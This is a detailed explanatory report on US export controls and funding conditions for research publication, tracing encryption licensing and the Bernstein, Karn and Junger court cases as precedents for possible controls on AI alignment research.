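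Under NSDD-189, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of information from federally funded research, the government is to control it by classifying it. An agency must decide before awarding a grant whether to classify the work, so researchers can refuse secret work instead of discovering at the end that they cannot publish. They still cannot be completely certain that they will be free to publish, because agencies must also periodically review existing grants for possible classification.

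### Whether BIS could take it away

One commenter on the 2015 proposal argued that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. BIS called this "incorrect" in the final rule because it can also control unclassified technology, and gave the example of government-funded research that fails the tests in section 734.8.

NSDD-189 does not rule out that answer. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't protect an AI company that pays for its own research. It bars restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the export control act is a statute. The directive is also executive policy, which a president can replace without Congress. It was still current in March 2026, according to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026),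 a briefing for university lawyers by the law firm Mayer Brown.

U.S. export law once included a policy in favour of scientific communication. A committee of the U.S. Senate (1983) proposed such a policy, citing the vital role of communication in scientific progress. The U.S. Code (2011) stated a policy of sustaining scholars' ability "freely to communicate research findings" through publication, teaching and conferences. The policy created no exemption and applied only "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Congress repealed the section containing the policy on 13 August 2018, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

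The replacement act has a broader aim, and its policy section requires officials to consider how export controls affect US leadership in science and technology and to avoid harming it. But the act also directs the president to prohibit unauthorised technology transfers to foreign persons inside the United States. A university could cite the leadership provision to challenge a new control on research, and BIS could cite the transfer provision to defend the control.

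Section 4813(b) of the U.S. Code is the closest thing to a statutory protection for research, though it does not mention fundamental research. It bars BIS from controlling items that section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, exempts from regulation. Those items include "information or informational materials", such as publications and films. The provision would protect a finished paper more than unpublished results, and its limits are uncertain. The exemption for informational materials does not cover items controlled under parts of the old export act, which Congress has since repealed.

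BIS could narrow section 734.8 by rule without first asking for public comment, because the U.S. Code exempts most export control functions from the usual duty to give notice and take comments. It also exempts them from the ordinary statute for challenging an agency's decisions in court. BIS chose to ask for comments before the 2016 revision, and changed its text in response. Researchers could still argue that a new rule was unconstitutional, as the encryption plaintiffs did in the 1990s.

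### Pressure through research funding

In 2025 and 2026, officials and legislators pressured open research mainly through conditions on federal funding. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced new restrictions in January 2026. *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* describes a ban on fundamental research awards to companies on a list of Chinese military companies, a shared repository of risk reviews, and plans for automated vetting and continuous monitoring.

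In March the department revised the matrix its officials use to review proposals. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026) explains that the number of federal lists officials must consult rose from four to thirteen. A university may not use the department's money for fundamental research in collaboration with any organisation on those lists. Co-authorship with someone who works at a listed organisation triggers measures to reduce the risk, and Hogan Lovells notes that papers often have many international authors, some of whom contributed very little. The new matrix is more lenient in one respect, as officials now look back five years instead of ten.

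These conditions can prevent a collaboration that the EAR permit. Under the EAR, the team can email its draft to a co-author in Shanghai without the email counting as an export, but it cannot use a Pentagon grant for the joint work if the co-author's university is on one of the thirteen lists. The ban also resembles the limits on participation that BIS lists among specific national security controls. If BIS treated the ban as such a control, a team that broke it might lose the fundamental research exclusion for its unpublished results. Mayer Brown also warns of a risk under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain government money on false terms.

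On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had ordered 30 universities to audit their links with listed foreign institutions. The universities had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research had been exposed, end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August, or lose eligibility for future federal research funding (Department of War, 2026). The list names 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*.

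The department did not name the universities, but an official said they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins, according to *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said most of the council's members had moved away from research partnerships with listed institutions after the first list appeared, and she worried that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for older partnerships. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that some institutions had cut foreign research ties by October to comply.

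Congress has considered going further. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both houses in September 2025, would extend the ban on funding joint fundamental research to all federal agencies and cover any Chinese university that does work in support of national defence. Mayer Brown listed it as legislation to watch in March 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it. Congress did not adopt an amendment to the 2026 defence bill that would have made universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and tell the Commerce Department about any later work for designated foreign entities.

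The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) supports this approach. It describes American research as still open and more secure than before, and calls for a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, automated vetting of proposals and more help from counter-intelligence officers. Its list of research security measures does not include government review of manuscripts. The strategy promises federal support for fundamental research in the physical and biological sciences where companies see too little profit, but favours partnerships with the private sector for AI.

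Funding conditions bind only researchers who want the money. If an agency used them to restrict alignment work, the conditions would affect a university team that depends on federal grants, but an AI company that pays for its own research could keep publishing.

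## How encryption research was licensed, 1977 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, nearly all serious American research on it took place inside the government, mainly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. University researchers then began to publish their own methods. Over the next two decades, officials tried to limit what those researchers could release, using patent secrecy, conditions on grants, voluntary review of manuscripts and export licences. The work was unclassified and many of the researchers had no government contract, so their experience is the closest American precedent for a control on alignment techniques.

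### A letter to the engineers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), an internal NSA history records that the agency considered the technique classified, although it accepted that the two had worked without classified material.

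In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium that would include similar work. He warned that the institute and the authors could be prosecuted under the arms export rules. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

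Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether it was safe to go on. Schwartz thought that publication was lawful and that the arms export statute was the only law the government was likely to use against it. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because they were not university employees and Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

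### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing it would harm national security.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device for protecting computers, and a foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent in October 1977. The following April, Davida received an order forbidding him to discuss the device's principles with anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June.

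A group of inventors, most of them from Seattle, also received a secrecy order, for a telephone and CB radio voice scrambler that Time reported would cost about $100. They were free of it by October 1978. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, later blamed Davida's order on middle managers who had not noticed that the material was already in the open literature. But he had approved the scrambler order himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that the agency should err on the side of national security.

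The Act applied only to people who wanted a patent. Inman said that if Davida had simply published in an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." The House Committee on Government Operations (1980), in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, found that most orders covered work that was already secret. In the 1979 fiscal year the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications that already had classification markings. The committee also found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

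### Pressure through grants

In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had looked into a similar claim two years earlier and found no law to support it. The foundation agreed to send the NSA relevant grant proposals for technical comment, but refused to accept unexplained recommendations against funding them.

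In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself, but Adleman refused its money because he feared the agency might classify his results. The foundation gave him a grant in December, on condition that it could review any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest's grant.

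### The Justice Department's doubts

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, that the arms rules as they stood could not require a licence for cryptographic ideas. The reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, was that the rules imposed a prior restraint on publication without meaningful safeguards. The opinion left open that a narrower scheme of compulsory manuscript review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and proper procedures. A later Justice Department memorandum describes the 1978 opinion as concerning ideas that scientists had developed without government supervision or support, so it gave less assurance to researchers with federal grants.

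Few researchers knew about the opinion at first because Press treated it as confidential advice. It became public only when a House subcommittee took evidence on it in 1980. Inman testified that he disagreed with it, as did the lawyers of the NSA and the Defense Department.

The State Department kept its rules but tried to clarify them in a newsletter in February 1980. It said researchers did not need approval to publish data within the United States, but did need it to disclose cryptographic technical data to foreign nationals, even in an academic talk or an informal discussion. The department exempted general mathematics and basic theory, but not "algorithms and other procedures purporting to have advanced cryptologic application". A professor could therefore publish an algorithm in an American journal, yet might have needed a licence to explain it to a foreign student before publication.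 By September the department had issued no licences that year for cryptographic technical data, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

Inman wanted stronger powers, similar to those the government has over nuclear secrets, but a bill drafted to grant them failed, and he turned to negotiation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The members had no security clearances, so they accepted as a working assumption, without seeing the evidence, that some cryptographic research could endanger national security.

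The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or follow the advice. Davida was the group's only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory.

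By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It found national security implications in two of them, and Wallerstein reports that the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field then produced fewer than 100 papers a year and had a few dozen researchers, a good share of whom seem to have co-operated. The NSA still worried that an author might not submit a major breakthrough for review, or might submit it to a journal at the same time, leaving the agency little chance to stop publication.

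The review continued for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it failed because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein had already cautioned that few other fields were as small as cryptography or had a single government agency that knew the subject so well. Alignment research is now a far larger field than cryptography was in 1982, and its researchers work in many countries.

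### Asking whether code was a munition

By the early 1990s, academic papers on encryption were fairly safe from export controls, but encryption programs were not. The US Munitions List placed cryptographic devices in Category XIII, "auxiliary military equipment", and the State Department applied the entry to software that could keep information secret. The department's public-domain exemption covered only technical data. Because the department classed encryption programs as defence articles, like the devices, publishing a program did not exempt it from control.

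The Commerce Department had its own list, which also mentioned encryption. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes significant overlap between the two sets of rules. From 1992 the State Department let Commerce handle exports of some mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find.

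A researcher who was unsure which rules applied could file a "commodity jurisdiction" request to have the State Department decide whether an item was on the Munitions List. The researcher described the item and enclosed a copy, and the department consulted other agencies, including the NSA on encryption. If the item was on the list, the researcher had to apply for a licence before exporting it. Daniel Bernstein and Philip Karn both used this procedure and later sued over the result.

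### Bernstein's request

Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It built a cipher out of a hash function, a procedure that reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint. People could export hash functions freely, because a fingerprint does not by itself let anyone send a secret message. Snuffle showed how little code it took to turn a hash function into an encryption program.

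He wanted to publish both a paper explaining the method and the program itself, in the programming language C. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. In August the department replied that Snuffle was a defence article and that he needed one.

It was unclear whether the reply covered the paper as well as the program, so Bernstein kept asking. His lawyers, Cohn, Tien and colleagues, say in *Brief for the Appellee* that officials once told him he could be prosecuted for putting his work in a public library. In July 1993 he filed separate requests for five parts of his work: the paper, the encryption program, the decryption program, and two sets of instructions in English. In September he appealed against the first decision but never received an answer. In October the department ruled on all five items together and again told him they were defence articles.

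Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later the State Department wrote that its decisions had not covered his academic paper. By then he had spent three years trying to learn whether he could publish it. His lawyers maintained that the program and the instructions were still subject to export controls.

The brief is partisan, but the dates support its main complaint. Officials had not exactly forbidden the paper, and Bernstein could perhaps have published it without asking. He asked because he risked a criminal conviction if he guessed wrong. Once he had asked, the rules set no firm deadline for an answer.

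### Karn's book and disk

Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested the rules more deliberately. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had the source code of several encryption programs in its back pages. The department answered in March that the book was in the public domain and outside its jurisdiction.

Karn then submitted a floppy disk containing the same source code. In May the department classified the disk as a defence article. It said the disk was not an exact copy of the printed pages, because each program had its own file that a user could easily compile into working software. Karn appealed within the department and lost in October. He appealed again to a more senior official, but in June 1995 the State Department (1995) reaffirmed that the disk belonged on the Munitions List. He sued that September.

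The disk took less effort to use than the book. Someone with the disk could compile the code in minutes, while someone with the book first had to type or scan the pages and correct the mistakes to get the same program. The government's lawyers argued that the disk was a functionally different product. Karn thought a rule could hardly protect national security if it let foreign readers have every line of the code but denied them the convenience of a disk.

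### The investigation of Philip Zimmermann

Unlike Bernstein and Karn, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, did not ask the government first. In 1991 he wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with methods the government might be unable to break. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and copies soon appeared abroad.

In 1993 the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and a federal grand jury in San Jose gathered evidence. Zimmermann had not sent the program to anyone overseas, so prosecutors would have had to argue that releasing it where foreigners could copy it amounted to an export. They never made that argument in court. In January 1996, after he had faced the threat of prison for about three years, they closed the investigation without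 charging him or giving a reason.

In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book. Cohn and colleagues report that when MIT Press asked whether it could publish an academic work containing encryption code, apparently the same book, officials opened a file, delayed for months and then refused to answer.

### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved most non-military encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce issued the new rules on 30 December. The move should have helped researchers, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not usually cover published software. But the order directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity", a reason Commerce still gives, and not to treat it as "technology".

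Commerce therefore made encryption software ineligible for the exclusions for published work, fundamental research and teaching materials. It also made the software ineligible for a provision that can free an item from control when foreign suppliers offer it. The rules already treated posting encryption code online as an export, as they still do for controlled code. Cohn and colleagues pointed out that an American needed a licence to post a program that anyone could download from an Australian website. The government agreed that Bernstein would still need a licence for his source code.

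Printed code remained free of export controls. The government presented this as proof that it wanted to control only working products, not ideas about cryptography, but it reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read. Academics responded to the distinction between printed and electronic code by asking, "They think terrorists can't type?" In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of a later version of PGP, which its publisher had exported legally, and rebuilt the program from them.

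The Commerce Department decided licence applications case by case. It had 90 days to decide each one or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal a refusal within the department, which had to answer only within "a reasonable time". The applicant could not publish the code electronically in the meantime. Exporting without a licence carried up to ten years in prison.

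The rules were especially hard on open-source projects, in which programmers in many countries work on shared code. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) describes the rules as they stood at the end of 1999. Encryption software needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and the Commerce Department would probably refuse one by default. A program with no cipher still counted as encryption software if it had a place where someone else could plug one in. A product made mostly abroad could fall under US rules if it used an American encryption library. Americans also needed permission to give foreigners certain kinds of technical help with encryption. Before Netscape released the source code of its web browser in 1998, it removed the encryption and the code that connected to it.

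### The relaxations from 2000

The Clinton administration announced looser export controls on encryption in September 1999. Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and a federal appeals court had ruled in Bernstein's favour that May.

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Authors could now post encryption source code on a public website without applying for a licence, as long as they charged no fee or royalty for commercial products developed from it. They had to email notice to the Commerce Department by the time they posted the code, but did not have to wait for a reply. They still could not knowingly send the code to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, but posting it where people in those countries might find it did not count as doing so.

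In October 2000 the Commerce Department extended the same treatment to free object code compiled from public source code, so a project could distribute the finished program as well as its source code. It also made it easier for companies to sell encryption products in the European Union and eight other countries.

At first these changes created an exception to the licence requirement, and the code stayed subject to the EAR. In January 2011 BIS, as the Commerce office is now called, removed public object code from the regulations if its source code met the conditions. In September 2016 it did the same for public source code, once the author had sent the email. In March 2021 it dropped the email requirement for standard cryptography, which produced the present rule.

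## Testing a publication control in court: Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Daniel Bernstein sued over the encryption rules in California, Philip Karn in Washington, D.C., and Peter Junger, a law professor, in Ohio. All three argued that requiring a licence for encryption source code violated the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Bernstein won four rulings in a row, Karn lost, and Junger lost before partly winning on appeal. The Supreme Court heard none of the cases, and the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any appeal court had issued a lasting ruling on the old ones.

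A judge ruling on a control on alignment research could borrow the reasoning from Bernstein's 1997 victory but would not have to follow it. That ruling came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and the appeal court later withdrew the opinion that upheld it. The case therefore did not settle that code is speech, though people often say it did. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls the 1997 victory "the leading case" on encryption and the First Amendment.

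### How courts choose a test

The government may restrict speech if it has a good enough reason, so a court that finds something is speech must still decide whether the First Amendment allows the restriction. How good the reason must be depends on the kind of restriction.

Judges call a rule content-based if it restricts speech because of its subject or message, and they usually apply strict scrutiny to it. Few rules pass this test, which requires the government to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest.

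If a rule has a purpose other than restricting speech and restricts it only incidentally, judges call the rule content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. The usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The rule must be within the government's powers and further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must restrict speech no more than the interest requires. Later cases relaxed the last condition, so the government does not have to choose the least restrictive rule available.

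Licensing raises a separate problem, because an official can silence a speaker by refusing permission or by never answering. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which involved a cinema owner who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove that the law allows it. Bernstein won because the encryption rules lacked these safeguards, so the judges never had to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny.

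### Three rulings from the trial court

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In the first ruling, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (April 1996), she refused the government's request to dismiss the suit. The government argued that his program, Snuffle, was conduct rather than speech because it was meant to do something rather than to communicate. Patel answered that recipes and instruction manuals are also functional and are still speech. She compared source code to the roll of a player piano, which directs an instrument rather than a musician, and saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and French or German.

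That ruling allowed the case to go ahead. It held that source code is speech and that a court could hear a constitutional challenge, even though Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the Munitions List. The judge said she was making no other substantive holdings.

In December, Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The licensing scheme failed all three Freedman requirements: the department had no deadline for decisions, applicants could not challenge a refusal in court, and officials never had to justify a refusal before a judge. She also found the exemption for academic information too vague, but upheld the definitions of "export" and "technical data".

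The judge had less freedom to rule on technical data, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, had already ruled on it. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a company had exported a tape-wrapping technique that could be used to make missile parts. The appeal court upheld the licensing rules but read them narrowly, as covering only data that related significantly and directly to a specific item on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. The judge doubted that *Edler* was still sound, but she had to follow it.

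Edler is in one respect a closer precedent than Bernstein for unwritten alignment know-how, because it concerned a method that one company passed to another rather than one a scientist wanted to publish. The Ninth Circuit has continued to uphold controls on such transfers. In 2012 it rejected a First Amendment defence from Chi Mak, an engineer convicted of trying to send naval technical data to China.

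By the time of the December ruling, President Clinton had ordered control of encryption software moved to the Commerce Department, and Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) struck those down as well. The government admitted at the hearing that the issues had hardly changed. The judge thought the Commerce rules were, if anything, less friendly to speech, because they treated encryption software more harshly than other software. She called the exemption for printed code irrational. The government conceded that a skilled reader could turn printed code into a working program, so the rule would hinder only people without that skill, who were probably not the greatest threat.

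The same ruling rejected an argument that alignment researchers might want to use. Bernstein argued that his code was protected as informational material under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency statute that then authorized the Commerce rules. The protection excluded items controlled under two sections of the old export act. The judge read this exclusion as covering whatever was on the control list at the time of the dispute, not only what was on it when Congress last amended the provision in 1994. On her reading, the government could remove software from the protection by adding it to the list. Because Congress has since repealed the two sections, it is unclear how much of her reasoning still applies under the present statute.

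She also accepted that encryption software was "property", which the emergency statute lets the president regulate if a foreigner has an interest in it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, read "property" more narrowly in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The court held that the parts of the service's software that nobody could alter or control were not property, so the Treasury could not block them under the statute. It did not need to decide whether the code was speech.

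The 1997 injunction protected only Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, so the government could still enforce the rules against other cryptographers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the judge suspended the injunction two weeks later while the government appealed.

### The appeal court's reasoning

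On 6 May 1999, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* by two votes to one. Cryptographers had testified that they use source code to state a method precisely, and that colleagues can compile the code and test whether the method is secure. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority, compared cryptographers' use of source code to the way mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

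Fletcher noted that the Snuffle code Bernstein submitted left out the hash function on which the method depended, so it was not the finished encryption product that some accounts describe. It could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function and compiled the result. Bernstein had written it to show how the method worked and to make a political point, because he thought it absurd to control encryption programs but not hash functions.

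The government's main argument was that source code can control a computer without communicating anything to anyone. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code until a compiler has translated it, so programmers write it partly for human readers. She also thought the argument was too broad, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands and the government could hardly claim a power to license speech for that reason. In a footnote she observed that the Supreme Court had not begun the draft-card case by asking whether burning the card had a practical use, such as keeping O'Brien warm.

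Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with US national security and foreign policy interests, and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. Fletcher thought this was little better than no limit at all. Bernstein could therefore bring a facial challenge, which attacks a whole scheme rather than one decision made under it, without first applying for a licence. Courts allow such challenges to licensing schemes only if the scheme is closely connected with expression. An official could misuse a building permit to punish a newspaper, for example, but that would happen too rarely to justify striking down permits in general. The encryption rules, by contrast, regularly put scientific writing in front of officials, and some people in the field were already censoring themselves.

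The rules lacked at least two of the Freedman safeguards. The 90-day limit stopped applying once the department referred an application to the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Fletcher did not decide whether the government also had to start the court case itself, because the Supreme Court's justices had disagreed about when that requirement applies.

Limiting the rules to exports did not help the government, because the majority was concerned with Bernstein's right to speak, not with any right of foreigners to listen. The rules also restricted speech inside the United States. A researcher could make the same argument against a control that used the deemed export rule to stop an American from explaining a method to a foreign colleague.

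### What the majority left open

Fletcher emphasised that the holding was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and thought much of it surely is not. It expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none and neither side had shown how cryptographers might use object code to express ideas. That omission matters for model weights, which nobody can read as a programmer reads source code.

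The majority also did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, so the judges did not apply the test for an outright ban on publication. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a court might have been lawful under this opinion.

The majority did indicate that it would be suspicious of a better-drafted scheme meant to stop ideas from spreading. Fletcher wrote that efforts to block scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, appeared to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". Bernstein's English instructions, which restated the code in prose, had an even stronger claim to protection than the code. A paper on an alignment method would have at least as strong a claim as those instructions.

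### Judge Nelson's dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson accepted that Bernstein used source code to express ideas, but thought this was unusual. Most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret, and only a few can understand a line of it. In Nelson's view, source code is a tool for building an encryption machine, and exporting it normally means supplying that tool. The rules covered encryption hardware as well as software, and they let scholars publish code in print. To Nelson, this showed that they were aimed at the capacity to encrypt, not at academic discussion.

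Nelson would therefore have rejected the facial challenge. But he thought Bernstein might still have a good claim that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, and would have sent the case back for the trial court to decide that. Fletcher objected that nothing in the record supported Nelson's view of how people used source code. That criticism was fair on the evidence before the court, but it also meant that a government with better evidence might do better in a later case.

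The third judge, Myron Bright, joined the majority but saw merit in Nelson's view that source code also controls computers and is not protected in that respect. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

The disagreement would matter just as much for alignment training code, which researchers read to learn how an experiment worked and companies run to train products. Under Nelson's approach, a court would ask which use was more common, whereas the majority needed to know only that researchers communicated through code.

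### How the case ended

The majority opinion lasted less than five months. The government asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, and on 30 September 1999 the court agreed and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with an archive of the case papers, Bernstein's lawyers asked the court to return the case to Judge Patel so she could examine the looser rules the Commerce Department had issued in January 2000. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back on 11 April 2000.

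In January 2002 Bernstein filed a new complaint, arguing that the remaining rules were still too burdensome. The government asked the judge to dismiss it or rule in its favour without a trial (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Defendants' Reply to Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2002). At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, assured the judge that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. He also said that commercial book publishers did not need licences, nor did people who published code in assembly language, which is close to the instructions a machine runs.

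The judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) quotes her as saying that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement" for a specific activity. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she dismissed the case for lack of standing, meaning that he had not shown the kind of injury a court can remedy. It dates the judgment to 8 July, but McCullagh (2003), reporting for CNET, dates the dismissal to 15 October.

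Bernstein therefore did not win a final judgment, but during his suit the government loosened its rules and told a judge that it would not enforce parts of what remained. That assurance concerned encryption and would not bind officials who wrote a rule on alignment techniques.

### Karn's disk

Karn had lost his case less than a month before Bernstein's first victory. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) called Karn's constitutional claims "meritless" and said Karn was asking a court to settle a policy question that belonged to Congress and the president. Karn was free to export the encryption code in a printed book, but the U.S. Department of State's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* stressed his admission that the code on his disk was only a few steps away from a working program.

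Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code and the programmers' comments in it. He found that the government wanted to control the disk because foreign intelligence targets might use the code to hide their communications, not because of what the code or comments expressed. He therefore treated the rule as content-neutral and applied the O'Brien test. National security was plainly an important interest, and he accepted that the rule was narrow enough. Karn argued that the book made the control pointless, but Richey regarded this as a disagreement with the president's policy.

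Trial judges Richey and Patel considered the same State Department rules and similar code. Richey focused on the government's reason for the control, and Patel on how much power it gave officials. Her objection applies even when the government has a legitimate reason for controlling code, because an official can still delay a licence indefinitely or refuse it for a bad reason.

Karn's defeat did not set a lasting precedent either. The appeal court in Washington sent the case back to the trial court in 1997, after the controls had moved to the Commerce Department, and no appeal court ever ruled on his First Amendment claim. When his law firm, Venable (1998), argued the claim again, it had to report that a federal judge in Ohio had just rejected the same argument.

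### Junger's website

That judge was James Gwin, and the plaintiff was Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. Junger wanted to put several encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but needed a licence to export the chapter in electronic form or most of the programs.

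Gwin ruled against Junger on 2 July 1998, expressly disagreeing with Judge Patel. He reasoned that people nearly always export encryption source code to transfer its ability to encrypt, and that the code is like an encryption device in this respect. Nelson quoted this reasoning at length in his dissent the following year.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed Gwin's decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

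The Sixth Circuit still thought that a court should consider what the code could do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it, and pointed to intermediate scrutiny as the right test. Under that test, the government would have to show that the danger was real and that its rule would reduce it directly and materially. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but the evidence before them did not show whether it did so here. They sent the case back to the trial court to consider the January 2000 rules.

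Junger's case is therefore the one to cite for an appeal court's authority that source code is speech. It helps researchers less than the withdrawn Bernstein opinion would have, because its test is easier for the government to meet. Alignment researchers could still use the test's requirement that a rule actually reduce the danger. Chinese companies already have the main published methods, so the government would have to explain what a control on later papers could achieve.

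### Code that runs at the click of a mouse

The Second Circuit, the appeal court for New York and two neighbouring states, developed the lenient approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program called DeCSS that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans the distribution of such tools. The trial judge ordered Corley not to post the program or knowingly link to copies of it.

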